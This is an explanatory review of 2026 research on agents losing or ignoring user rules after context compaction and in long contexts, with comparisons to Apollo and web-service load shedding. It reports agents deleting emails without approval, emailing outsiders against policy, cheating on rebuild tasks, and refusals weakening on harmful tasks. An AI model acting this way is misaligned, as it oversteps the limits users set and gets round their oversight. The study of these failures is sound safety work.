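The comparison works for a coding agent's old tool output, which the agent can usually drop because it can retrieve it later. It fails for the user's rules, which the agent has to keep. If a check is missing, pausing is better than carrying on without it, since the agent can normally wait. The comparison is even looser for a general assistant that handles email and payments, because its rules arrive in conversation and it may be unable to take back what it sends.

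Agents that drive, trade or control machinery resemble the lander in the most important respect, because they have to keep working through an overload. They therefore have the most to gain from Apollo's method, but it depends on known running times and a tested list of essential work, and both are hard to provide with a language model. A developer could get closer to this method by putting the essential functions, such as braking or a limit on losses, in ordinary software with a known running time. The system could then lose the language model and still perform those functions.

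## Experiments on rules lost when an agent's context is compacted

A rule that exists only in the conversation survives compaction only if the summary includes it. Three studies from 2026 measured how often this happens, using very different agents and tasks. One found a survival rate of 17% and another found 81%. All three also examined whether agents then break the rules they have lost, which is harder to establish.

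### An inbox and one instruction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) based an experiment in *Lost in Context Compaction* on a real incident in which an agent deleted a user's emails. They built an inbox of 460 emails and asked an agent to suggest which ones to delete, with the side constraint "don't act until I tell you to." The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Its delete tool required no approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard against it deleting emails too early.

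The emails came to about 157,000 tokens. Once the context passed 100,000, the harness replaced it with a summary, and a scripted user sent a phrase such as "Keep going" to tell the agent to continue. The scripted user never approved a deletion. The researchers took 20 runs to the point of compaction and continued each one five times, which made 100 sessions.

No agent deleted anything before compaction. Afterward, agents deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In one of these, the request had been for suggestions, but the summary listed the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

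An agent might also become more likely to start deleting because it has read more of the inbox, and no group of agents continued without compaction to test this. Comparing sessions whose summaries kept the rule with those whose summaries lost it avoids this problem. The rule was missing from the summary in 75 sessions, and agents deleted emails in 28 of them (37%). It was present in the other 25, and agents deleted emails in 2 of them (8%). The gap is large, but the 25 sessions came from only five summaries.

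Wang and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the rule restated in the user's first message after compaction. The number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool in the same step, and eventually deleted eight emails. Restating the rule didn't change the rest of the summary, so an agent could still read there that its job was to delete things.

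### Length, position and wording

To measure this more broadly, the same researchers wrote 15 rules, such as replying only in bullet points or never writing the user's phone number into a file. They inserted each rule into 50 records of chats, tool use or online research, each about 100,000 tokens long, which gave 750 tests of most compaction methods on each kind of record. A judge model was used to check whether the summary still stated the rule. Its verdicts matched a human reader's on all 50 summaries that both checked.

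On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate varied widely by method. Two methods that don't use a language model to write a summary preserved almost none of the rules. One keeps the last five turns of the conversation, and the other deletes words that a small classifier considers dispensable. Summaries by models that anyone can download preserved about 9%. Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, preserved about half, ranging from 6.7% to 98% depending on the kind of record and the wording of the summary prompt.

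Both the length of the record and the position of the rule made a difference. These are the survival rates for gpt-oss-120b on records of tool use, with one common summary prompt:

| Where the user stated the rule | 50,000-token record | 100,000-token record |
|---|---|---|
| First message | 59% | 36% |
| Middle of the record | 70% | 57% |
| Last message | 81% | 80% |

At 10,000 tokens, survival on these records reached about 90%. The summaries stayed at a few hundred words whether the record had 10,000 tokens or 100,000, so a rule in a longer record has to share the same space with far more material.

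Wang and colleagues attribute the effect of position to distance from the instruction to summarize, which comes at the end. The model picks up rules close to that instruction more reliably. The table fits this explanation, because halving the record brings an early rule much nearer to the end but hardly moves a late one. Rules that a user states at the start are therefore most at risk of being lost.

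Changing how a rule was worded helped a little. With a different summary prompt, 9% of plainly stated rules survived on the tool-use records. Putting "This is an important constraint:" in front of the rule raised that to 22%, the phrase "For the rest of this session" raised it to 18.5%, and using both raised it to 24%. Repeating a rule also helped, mostly over the first ten repetitions, and the benefit leveled off by about thirty.

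To test how the losses affected behavior, the researchers gave gpt-oss-120b requests that the rules covered, such as asking it to email a colleague when the rule said to draft emails and let the user send them. The test used six of the rules and excluded responses too unclear to judge. After compaction, the model followed the rule 32% of the time, close to the 28% measured when it had never received the rule. When the rule appeared right after the summary, the model followed it 99.7% of the time.

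The 99.7% comes from a test in which the model had to answer one request with the rule directly in front of it. The inbox agent kept working for many steps after a single reminder, which may explain why 13 of its sessions still went wrong.

### What agents do without the rule

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested whether losing a rule leads a model to break it, using seven models. Each session began with a rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, followed by ordinary work and then a request to do what the rule forbade. Code checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden action, such as an outside address in the recipient field, so the count of violations did not depend on another model's opinion.

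No model broke the rule while it was still in the context, but after one compaction the models broke it in 30% of runs. Each single-model figure below comes from 27 runs.

| Model | Violations with no rule given | Violations after compaction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 19% |
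| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 30% |

DeepSeek's model did worse after compaction than when it had never received a rule. Chen suggests that the summary made the pending task look normal while leaving out the reason not to do it. But the difference is 16 runs against 10, so it could be chance.

In 405 runs with five of the models, a judge model also checked whether the summaries still contained the rule. In some of these runs, Chen had planted text meant to push the rule out. The agents never broke the rule in the 90 runs where the summary kept it, but they broke it in 38% of the 315 runs where the summary dropped it. That figure is well below 100% because models often decline such requests even without the rule.

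Summaries that lose a rule might be worse in other ways, so this split doesn't prove that the missing rule caused the violations. To test this, Chen edited a summary by hand and gave both versions to GLM-5.1. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none when the rule was put back and everything else stayed the same. The model also never broke the rule in a long, uncompacted context, so length alone did not cause the violations.

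These conditions are harsh because every session ended with a direct request for the forbidden action and the summaries were very short. When Chen allowed summaries of 300 words instead of 15, the share of rules that survived rose from 23% to 88%, and violations fell from 28% to 7%.

### Swapping the summary writer

In the main test, each model worked from its own summary, so a high violation rate could mean that it summarized badly or acted badly. Chen separated these two causes by having three models write summaries for each other. Each percentage is a violation rate over 15 runs.

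| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM had seemed immune in the main test, but it broke the rule in more than half of its runs when it worked from a summary written by DeepSeek or Claude. Violations stayed low when any of the models worked from GLM's summaries. Chen concludes that the model writing the summary causes the failure, not the model acting on it.

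The model that writes the summary affects violations more than the model that acts on it, but both matter. Averaged across the table, the violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on which model wrote the summary, and from 29% to 55% depending on which model acted. Given the same DeepSeek summaries, DeepSeek's model broke the rule nearly three times as often as Claude did, so a careful acting model can partly make up for a bad summary.

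A model that summarizes well in one harness may not in another. GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 14 of 20 runs with the summarizing component of LangMem, a memory library for agents.

### Company rules and learned norms

Five of Chen's nine rules were specific to an organization: no email to outsiders, English only, status reports through a set channel, deployment in one region, and no purchase over $100. The other four were norms that a model learns in training, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number and not deleting a production database. After compaction, violations rose by 50 percentage points for the organization's rules and by 6 points for the learned norms, two of which showed no increase.

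Deleting a written rule makes little difference if the model learned the same norm in training. For example, a model will usually refuse to give out a Social Security number even without a written rule. But it can't learn from training that a particular company requires approval for purchases over $100. When that rule disappears from the context, the model has no way to distinguish a purchase that needs approval from ordinary helpful work.

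This also makes the problem easy to miss, because safety tests mostly involve actions that any company would forbid, and losing the written rule matters least in those cases.

Chen found no increase in violations when the rule was in the system message, the opening instructions that the harness in this test preserved through compaction. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user's message, by 45 for rules that reached the agent through stored memory, and by 33 for rules that came through a tool's output. Which rules are at risk therefore depends partly on how they reached the agent, which has little to do with their importance.

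### Frontier models on long tasks

Chen's sessions were short, and Wang and colleagues mostly pasted their rules into existing records. Salle and colleagues had stronger models, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex, fill their own contexts by working for hours. A fourth model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, rarely filled enough of its context to need compaction. The tasks were to reproduce machine-learning papers, train small language models, and rebuild existing programs. The researchers set the harness to compact at 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, well before most of the models' context windows were full, to compare runs with few and many compactions.

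Early compaction did not measurably change task scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the two models with context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored about 0.60 on reproducing papers when compaction happened at 260,000 tokens or later, but 0.38 when it happened at 160,000.

The stable scores may be due more to the tasks than to the summaries, since a coding agent's progress is in files that it can reopen after compaction. In *CompAct-Bench*, a separate group (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on a wider range of work. They chose tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three, then replaced its history partway through with a summary about a tenth as long. Averaged across summaries by twelve models, the agent finished only 56.7% of the tasks. It finished 68.5% with summaries by the best of them, Claude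 Opus 5. Some of the shortfall would probably have occurred without compaction, since the agent had no more steps than its earlier successful run had used. But the difference between task types fits the explanation about files. When compaction came three quarters of the way through, the agent finished 86% of coding tasks but 35% of web searches, where the evidence it had gathered existed only in its context.

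Rules are more like search evidence than like code. In the program-rebuilding tasks, three rules against cheating appeared once, in the first message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. A judge model checked every summary for these rules, and its verdicts closely matched those of a person who labeled 110 summaries.

The first summary in a run had lost 0.92 of the three rules on average. The tenth had lost 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The models differed greatly:

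| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules missing from the average summary, out of three | 0.51 | 1.76 | 2.73 |
| Summaries missing all three | 0% | 25% | 80% |
| Runs with a datable violation | 12 | 11 | 10 |
| Of these, runs that broke a rule before any compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |

Because of these differences, the averages probably overstate how fast rules disappear within a run. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, the GPT models compacted 15 and 28 times per run and Claude only 5, so the thirtieth summaries came mostly from models that had been losing more rules from the start.

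Still, losses are likely to build up, because each new summary draws on the previous one and nothing restores a rule once it is lost. In a separate test by Chen, violations rose from 0% with no compaction to 78% after four rounds. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) includes a log that shows one way repeated rewriting loses information. An agent's summary recorded a customer's favorite skincare brand. As the summary grew, that line moved from 40% of the way through the text to 93%. The summary then exceeded its word limit, the harness cut it from the end, and within five more sessions the brand was gone. A rule in the same position would also have been lost.

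### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions between people and coding agents. A model extracted 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction and that still applied. The next summary preserved 81% of them, or about 75% according to a second, stricter judge.

Summaries dropped 6% of the requirements that described a feature to build, but 36% of the instructions on how to work, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of the limits on what to change or leave alone.

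The mix of rules helps explain why the 81% survival rate in the real sessions is so much higher than Wang and colleagues' 17%. Over a third of the constraints in the real sessions were feature requirements, which almost any summary of the work would mention. Wang and colleagues counted only rules that could disappear without changing the task itself. But the mix explains only part of the gap, since even in the worst categories, rules in the real sessions survived more than 60% of the time.

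Where the rules appeared probably contributed too. Wang and colleagues stated each rule once, in the first message of a record that could contain over a hundred conversations joined together. In a real session, people state rules throughout and return to the ones they care about. The two judges also applied different standards. The judge for the real sessions accepted a constraint that the summary clearly implied, while Wang and colleagues' judge required the rule to be stated as an instruction, though it allowed a paraphrase.

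Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints that people had written in real reports of software problems, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of them. Since real rules were also easily lost, the choice of summary writer, rather than the use of artificial rules, probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. The 17% includes small open models and two methods that don't summarize, whereas the real sessions came from Claude Code. Neither study ran the other's summary writers on its own rules, so how much each factor contributes is still a guess.

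### Whether lost rules caused the cheating

In their main discussion, Salle and colleagues write that cheating began before the first compaction, so lost rules cannot explain why agents started to cheat. Their detailed timing supports this for Claude Opus 4.6 but not for the two GPT models. In ten of Claude's twelve datable cases, the cheating came before the first compaction, when the rules were still in its context. It usually started within about the first 30 steps of runs that lasted roughly 1,400. The GPT models broke a rule before the first compaction in only 1 of 21 cases. In 15 of the 21, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the rule.

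The GPT models' summaries dropped most of the rules nearly every time, so almost anything these agents did late in a run would have followed a summary with a missing rule, whether or not the omission caused it.

The researchers therefore compared rules that a summary had kept with rules that it had dropped, excluding runs in which the agent had cheated before the first compaction. Before the next compaction, agents broke dropped rules in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and broke retained rules in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). In the real coding sessions, when a constraint came up again, agents broke 7 of 24 dropped constraints (29%) and 26 of 137 retained ones (19%). Both comparisons suggest that dropping a rule makes violations more likely, but with so few violations, either difference could easily be due to chance. Cheating may also cause the omission, since an agent that is already cheating has little reason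 to copy the rule it is breaking into its notes.

*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) provides further evidence that a missing rule does not necessarily lead to bad behavior. Santos-Grueiro replayed real agent records with less and less room in the context and found that some ways of managing the context dropped or weakened rules stored as ordinary history. But in a separate controlled test of behavior, the model proposed no unsafe actions in 90 attempts.

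These results are compatible with Chen's. Chen ended every session by asking for the forbidden action, and Wang and colleagues' agent had a delete tool and had been asked to pick out emails in an inbox for deletion. But an agent rebuilding a program can work for hours without much reason to use the internet. Losing a rule seems to cause harm when the agent's next step is what the rule prohibited, and nobody notices the loss until then.

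### Why summaries drop rules

Summarization prompts are mostly about continuing the work. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the one used by Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent. That prompt lists "constraints, or user preferences" among the things to include, but the summary's stated purpose is "helping the next LLM seamlessly continue the work." Salle and colleagues also asked for constraints that should persist in their prompt, and the models still dropped them.

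Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue, and that it needs rules only to continue correctly. A rule such as "Don't use the internet" doesn't tell an agent which file to edit next. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a summary as a prediction of what the session will need. The need for a prohibition is hard to predict, because the prohibition has no effect on the work until the agent is about to break it.

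Usefulness can't fully explain why some rules are lost. A rule is equally useful wherever the user states it, but in Wang and colleagues' test, rules survived 36% of the time when stated in the first message and 80% when stated in the last. Some rules must be lost because the model overlooks them in a very long text. But position can't explain the sixfold gap between feature requests and limits on what to touch, unless users state their limits much earlier.

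Wang and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the summary prompt that told the model to preserve every lasting constraint from the user. On the chat records, the share of constraints that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. So the models could preserve some constraints they had been leaving out, but even with this instruction they left out most of the constraints.

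Summaries can also change the information they carry over. Woolford and Suzuki reran a coding session from just before its first compaction, when the agent had already settled on a plan. Without compaction, the agent stuck to the plan in all 15 runs. With an ordinary summary, it did so in only 13 of 35, because the summaries described the plan's central idea as unworkable and the agent took this for its own earlier finding.

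Summaries can also state permissions or restrictions that have no basis in the record. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found that this was rare in two small open models tested on new tasks. At most 1.3% of summaries contained a false permission and at most 2.4% a false restriction. But when Chu replaced the false permissions with neutral filler, unauthorized actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, though a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48. One summary described an approval as conditional when the person who gave it had already withdrawn it. Apollo's computer could lose an important job when it restarted, but it never added a false permission to its own tables.

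Compaction is a form of load shedding, and what it drops depends mainly on how useful the text looks for the current task and very little on how critical it is. The most critical sentence in the inbox experiment was "don't act until I tell you to," because without it the user could lose their email. That sentence was no help in working through 460 messages, and three quarters of the summaries left it out.

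## Experiments on rules ignored while still in the context

When Wang and colleagues put the lost rule back after compaction, agents still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. A preserved rule is only one of the things in the context that the model can take into account. Nothing forces the rule to outweigh the rest, whereas Apollo's Executive compared priority numbers mechanically. A harness that copies every rule into every summary would keep the rules from being lost, but the model could still break them.

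Models often follow rules that are still in the context. In Chen's experiments, no model broke such a rule, and a larger set of 270 runs with five models gave the same result. But each session had only one rule, and a separate check on the effect of length used just 5,900 tokens. Experiments with longer contexts or more rules gave less reassuring results.

### Rules in a long conversation

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models in 4,416 simulated debugging sessions. On the second turn, the model read a policy file with eight rules about the format of its answers. Three were requirements, such as including an incident number in every response, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. The user then mostly told the model to keep investigating. At some point between turns 5 and 25, the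 user asked for a detailed report, and a program checked it against all eight rules.

Gamage concludes that prohibitions weaken as a conversation grows while requirements persist. The main evidence comes from Mistral Large 3, which followed the ban on bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but always included the required incident number. Results for individual rules exist for only four models and are more mixed. Each percentage below comes from about 30 sessions.

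| Model | Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 16 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | No bullet points | 73% | 33% | 20% |
| Mistral Large 3 | No code blocks | 100% | 77% | 53% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | No bullet points | 60% | 27% | 10% |
| Qwen 3.5 | End with an audit tag | 47% | 40% | 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | No bullet points | 77% | 60% | 63% |
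| Nemotron 120B | End with an audit tag | 43% | 80% | 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | No bullet points | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The models kept following most of the other prohibitions. Compliance with the ban on the word "however" never fell below 90% in any of the four models, and Gemma 4 broke a rule in only 2 of 363 sessions. But Qwen 3.5 left out a required tag in more than half of its reports from the start. Bullet points may be a special case, because models tend to write summaries as lists and the user had just asked for a summary. The bullet-point rule also wasn't a pure prohibition, since the file included an instruction to use numbered lists instead.

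Gamage favors the explanation that the policy gets less of the model's attention as text accumulates after it. The number of tokens in the context predicted failures, and adding the number of turns barely improved the prediction. No session went much beyond 35,000 tokens, so these failures can happen before a context is nearly full.

Another explanation is that models copy their own earlier responses. Each response that includes the incident number gives the next one an example to follow, but a response that avoids bullet points does not visibly demonstrate the rule against them. A response that uses bullet points sets a bad example. Gamage acknowledges that the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

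The kind of text that piles up may matter too. In some sessions, Gamage added descriptions of 20 extra cloud-computing tools, about 10,000 tokens in all, which cut Mistral's compliance with the bullet-point rule at turn 5 from 73% to 50%. Gamage then tried filler descriptions of similar length on two other models. The filler accounted for 38% of the extra failures in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none in Llama 3.3 70B, so most of the harm in these two models came from the content of the tool descriptions.

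An operator who monitored the agent only by looking for the incident number could easily miss these failures. At turn 13, every report from Mistral contained the number, but 63% of them broke the bullet-point rule.

Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every seven to ten turns for the two worst-affected models, but none of the experiment's three conditions tested this. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews some supporting evidence from MMMT-IF, a 2024 test in which users added formatting requirements during conversations about images. Average compliance fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the twentieth. Repeating all the requirements at the end of the input raised it by 22 points.

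All of these rules concerned the form of an answer. Gamage argues that "never reveal a password" has the same structure as "never use bullet points" and should weaken in the same way, but doesn't test this. Chen's results give some reason to doubt it, since models reliably obeyed visible rules about emails and purchases.

### Trained refusals in a long context

Trained norms mostly survived compaction in Chen's tests, but they may still weaken as the context grows, so training a rule into the model may not avoid the problem.

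In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models simulated tools and harmful tasks, such as fraud and disinformation. They padded the context with up to 200,000 tokens of random text, fiction, encyclopedia articles or other tasks. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of the harmful tasks without padding and nearly 40% with 200,000 random tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the context grew. The paper reports a drop to about 10% in its abstract but a drop by half in its results section. GPT-5 kept refusing most of the tasks, and DeepSeek-V3.1 changed little until it approached its context limit.

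Refusal rates were not a reliable measure of safety. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the context grew, but by 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so it could not carry out harmful ones either. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered many of its new refusals.

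The timing of an agent's refusal also matters. In a small share of cases, models refused only after making one or more tool calls. An agent that gathers information about a victim and then declines to send the message has already completed part of the harmful task.

These models were fairly small or older, and contexts rarely contain random text. Still, the results suggest that a refusal rate measured on short prompts may not hold after an agent has worked for hours.

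### Too many rules at once

Even a short context may contain more rules than a model can follow. *AGENTIF* (2025), a test based on real agent applications, uses instructions that average 1,723 words and about 12 rules. Models generally complied less when the instructions were longer or contained more rules.

*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) describes a test called IFScale, in which a model writes a business report that has to include up to 500 given words, each counting as one instruction. The best of 20 models included 68% of the 500 words. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were nearly perfect up to about 150 words, while the weakest models struggled with a few dozen.

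Those limits are already out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for agents, reran the experiment in May 2026 and reported the results in *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. The newer models included all 500 words, so Arize lengthened the list. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to miss words at around 750. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000.

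That is a tenfold improvement in about a year, but including a word is an unusually easy instruction to follow. The model only has to write the word once, whereas it has to follow a rule such as "ask before deleting" at every step. A score of 99% on 5,000 words also leaves about 50 missing, which hardly matters for business terms but could matter a great deal for safety rules.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) used far fewer rules but more varied ones. Each prompt combined 1 to 12 rules from 36 types, such as writing an exact number of paragraphs, avoiding a letter or starting sentences in alphabetical order. A program checked every rule. GPT-5.5, the best of 15 models, followed every rule in fewer than half of its answers once prompts contained seven rules. Twelve of the models fell below half with three or fewer.

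Vasileva found that failures on different rules were almost independent, so the chance of following every rule is roughly the individual chances multiplied together. For seven rules that a model follows 90% or 99% of the time each:

0.90⁷ ≈ 0.48

0.99⁷ ≈ 0.93

A model that looks dependable on any one rule may therefore break at least one of seven about half the time. The limit of seven shouldn't be applied directly to agents, because avoiding the letter "e" is much harder than most user requests. The probabilities of following each rule still multiply when the rules are easy, provided their failures are also independent.

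Kutomanov tried to measure a model's capacity directly. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model could handle 37 or 38 rules with 95% of the replacements correct. This limit is a little like the lunar module's eight core sets, but the Executive raised an alarm when a program requested a ninth, while a model with too many rules usually just makes more mistakes.

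### When added requirements damage the work

Adding rules can also make an agent worse at its main task. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (*Constraint decay*, 2026) asked coding agents to build the same web service with increasingly strict requirements for its internal structure. At the lowest level, the agent only had to use a particular web framework. At the highest, it also had to divide the code into four layers, use a particular database, and access it through a particular software library. The service's outward behavior stayed the same, so the researchers could run the same 291 checks on every version.

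The more capable combinations of model and agent software passed 30 percentage points fewer checks, on average, at the highest level than at the lowest. Results varied widely:

| Model and agent software | Fewest requirements | Most requirements |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 with OpenHands | 95.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next with Mini-SWE-Agent | 86.4% | 46.1% |
| GPT-5.2 with Mini-SWE-Agent | 78.2% | 48.0% |
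| GPT-5-mini with OpenHands | 65.8% | 52.2% |

These percentages measure whether the service worked, not how many requirements the agent forgot. Some of the decline may reflect a harder job, since a program with a database has more ways to go wrong. Errors in handling data caused about 45% of the logic failures. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that a developer who keeps adding requirements to an agent's instructions may get worse work even when the agent follows them.

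### Which rules models drop

A rule's position seems to matter most in moderately long lists. In IFScale, Jaroslawicz and colleagues compared errors in the last third of the list with errors in the first third. The two were about equal for short lists. As the lists grew, models increasingly favored early instructions, most strongly at 150 to 200, but at 300 or more they missed words almost evenly throughout. Vasileva shuffled the order of up to 12 rules and found that position explained less than 0.1% of the variation in success. Putting the safety rule first may therefore help in a moderately long prompt, but it does little in a short or very long one.

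The type of rule has a clearer effect, though not quite the one Gamage describes. In Vasileva's test, with each added rule, rules about structure lost twice as much of their original success rate as rules about vocabulary. Models always wrote the right number of paragraphs when that was the only rule, but did so in only 40% of checks overall. They avoided a forbidden word in 90% of checks overall, which agrees with Gamage's result for "however." Kutomanov reports that Mittal (2026) also found that a second task hardly affected compliance with prohibitions. Compliance with requirements for the end of an answer fell most, by up to 50%.

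The common factor in these results is probably how much continuous effort a rule takes. A model can avoid one word without counting, but to meet an exact word count it has to keep track until the end. Rules that oppose a strong habit, such as writing summaries in bullet points, may be hard for a different reason. An instruction like "ask before each deletion" could have both problems, because it applies throughout a long task and requires the agent to stop when it would otherwise continue.

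None of these tests shows whether models drop the least important rules first. Every keyword in IFScale mattered equally, and Vasileva didn't rank the rules by importance. The evidence suggests that position and difficulty affect which rules fail, and neither is a good guide to how important a rule is.

### When instructions conflict

For a model, the nearest equivalent to priority numbers is a ranking of instructions in words, such as "company policy overrides requests from users." Obeying the ranking matters only when two instructions conflict.

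Vasileva created 444 prompts with contradictory rules and recorded which rule the models broke. When a prompt banned the letter "e" but required a word containing it, the models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. When a prompt banned digits but required numbers that added up to a given total, they avoided digits in 91% of cases and never produced the total. Vasileva summarizes the second result as a prohibition beating a requirement, but the models favored the requirement in the first pair. In both pairs, they kept the rule that seems easier to satisfy.

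The prompts did not say which rule should take priority, so the results show what models do by default. If models follow the easier rule when no ranking is given, they are more likely to ignore a safety rule that is hard to follow.

Chen's experiments come closer to testing a ranking of instructions, because a standing company rule conflicted with a later user request. The rule was always followed when it was visible. But it was also always the more cautious instruction, so a model that preferred caution would have produced the same result as one that understood which instruction had authority.

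Gamage's policy file ranked its rules above any later user instruction. Models still used bullet points, though the user never asked for them. Ranking instructions cannot help when a rule conflicts with the model's own habits rather than with another instruction.

A direct test would state which of two instructions ranks higher, then reverse the ranking without changing the instructions. Suppose one instruction allows an agent to delete old backups and the other forbids it. If the agent follows the higher-ranked instruction each time, the ranking works something like a priority number. If it refuses both times, it is being cautious, and if it deletes both times, the ranking has no effect. Repeating the test with a nearly full context would show whether the ranking still works under load.

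### When the budget runs out

Following more rules can take more time. In IFScale, o4-mini took 12 seconds to write a report with 10 required words and 436 seconds with 250, while o3's time rose from 26 to 220 seconds. A crowded context can therefore cause a shortage of computing time, and a harness with a fixed time limit might cut off the model before it finishes.

Arize found that with more than 5,000 required words, Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output allowance on internal reasoning and produced little or no report. GPT-5.5 occasionally started a report, then stopped and said it could not finish. In a safety review, a harness could at least detect an empty answer.

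When o3 had to include 500 specified words, it kept its reports so short that about every third word had to be one of them. The reports became much less coherent, so the main task suffered along with compliance.

Letting models revise their answers or try again helps less than one might expect. Vasileva asked three models to check and revise their own answers. The share of answers that satisfied every rule rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not rise for Claude Opus 4.7. Giving other models five attempts, and counting a success if any attempt satisfied every rule, raised success by at most 22 to 24 points. If the attempts had been independent, success would have risen by more than 50 points, so the models must often have failed on the same prompts each time. An agent that uses spare time to check its own compliance may likewise miss the same rule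 again.

None of these experiments made an agent choose between finishing its task and carrying out a safety step. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, which had no safety step, hurried models sometimes stopped reasoning almost at once. This suggests that a safety check might be among the first things a hurried agent drops.

A good test would give an agent a job with three parts: essential work, optional work and a safety check. For example, it might have to free up disk space, write a report on what it removed, and confirm that a backup exists before deleting anything. Researchers would first run the job with plenty of tokens, time and money, then reduce one of these until the agent could complete only two of the three parts. They would mainly measure how often the agent deleted files without checking for a backup, compared with how often it skipped the report or stopped.

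Experiments would have to vary how much of the agent's budget the check uses separately from how important the check is. Otherwise, an agent that skipped a check might only be avoiding steps that use a lot of its budget. Some runs should show the agent its remaining budget and others should not, to distinguish an agent that decides to skip the check from one that runs out of budget before reaching it. The context should also stay about the same length in every run, since a long context can by itself make an agent less likely to follow rules.

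Researchers should use the log of tool calls to determine whether the agent made the check, because an agent may report a check it never made. They should also record whether the agent discloses a skipped check in its final report. If it does, the user can look for the backup before the next deletion.

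## Deployed systems whose safety checks were overloaded

Large online services get overloaded by accident, unlike the agents in the experiments, which researchers overloaded on purpose. Engineers at the companies that run these services have had to decide which requests to refuse, and they can usually label those requests in advance. Companies that offer AI safety filters must also decide what to do with a request when the filter itself doesn't return a result.

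### Requests labeled by criticality

At Google, a request from one program to another carries one of four labels. Google's *Handling Overload*, a chapter of the company's book on running reliable services, defines them:

| Label | Used for |
|---|---|
| CRITICAL_PLUS | Requests whose failure would seriously affect users |
| CRITICAL | Requests from live services, by default; users would notice a failure, but it might be less serious |
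| SHEDDABLE_PLUS | Batch jobs, by default; they can try again minutes or hours later |
| SHEDDABLE | Work that will often be partly unavailable and occasionally fail completely |

Google expects each service to have enough capacity for all the traffic it foresees at the top two priority levels. As a server's load rises, it refuses requests at the lowest level first, then at each higher level in turn.

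Many people believe Apollo 11's computer did roughly this. Google can do it because the label, unlike an Apollo priority number, measures only importance. As-you-type search suggestions have to arrive fast, but Google drops them early because users can manage without them.

A program that receives a labeled request passes the same label on to any requests it makes in turn. For an AI safety check, this default could be a mistake. Suppose an agent works overnight as a batch job and asks a second model to review each action. The review would inherit SHEDDABLE_PLUS from the agent, so an overloaded reviewer would refuse it before refusing any live user's request. Google lets engineers override the label at particular points, and a safety review is an obvious candidate. (The chapter comes from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*. The company has since rewritten the book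 completely, so the details may have changed.)

*Enhancing Netflix Reliability with Service-Level Prioritized Load Shedding* (Mendiratta, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published by Netflix, reports measurements from a real overload of a service that handles two kinds of request. One comes from a viewer who has pressed play, and the other, called a pre-fetch, comes from a device that is getting a video ready in case the viewer chooses it. If a pre-fetch fails, the video only starts a little later. The service used to refuse both kinds equally when overloaded. The engineers changed it so that pre-fetches got only the capacity that viewers' requests left over.

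They first tested the change by adding a two-second delay to pre-fetch calls on two servers. Both kinds of request began to fail on the server with the old rule, while every viewer's request succeeded on the server with the new one.

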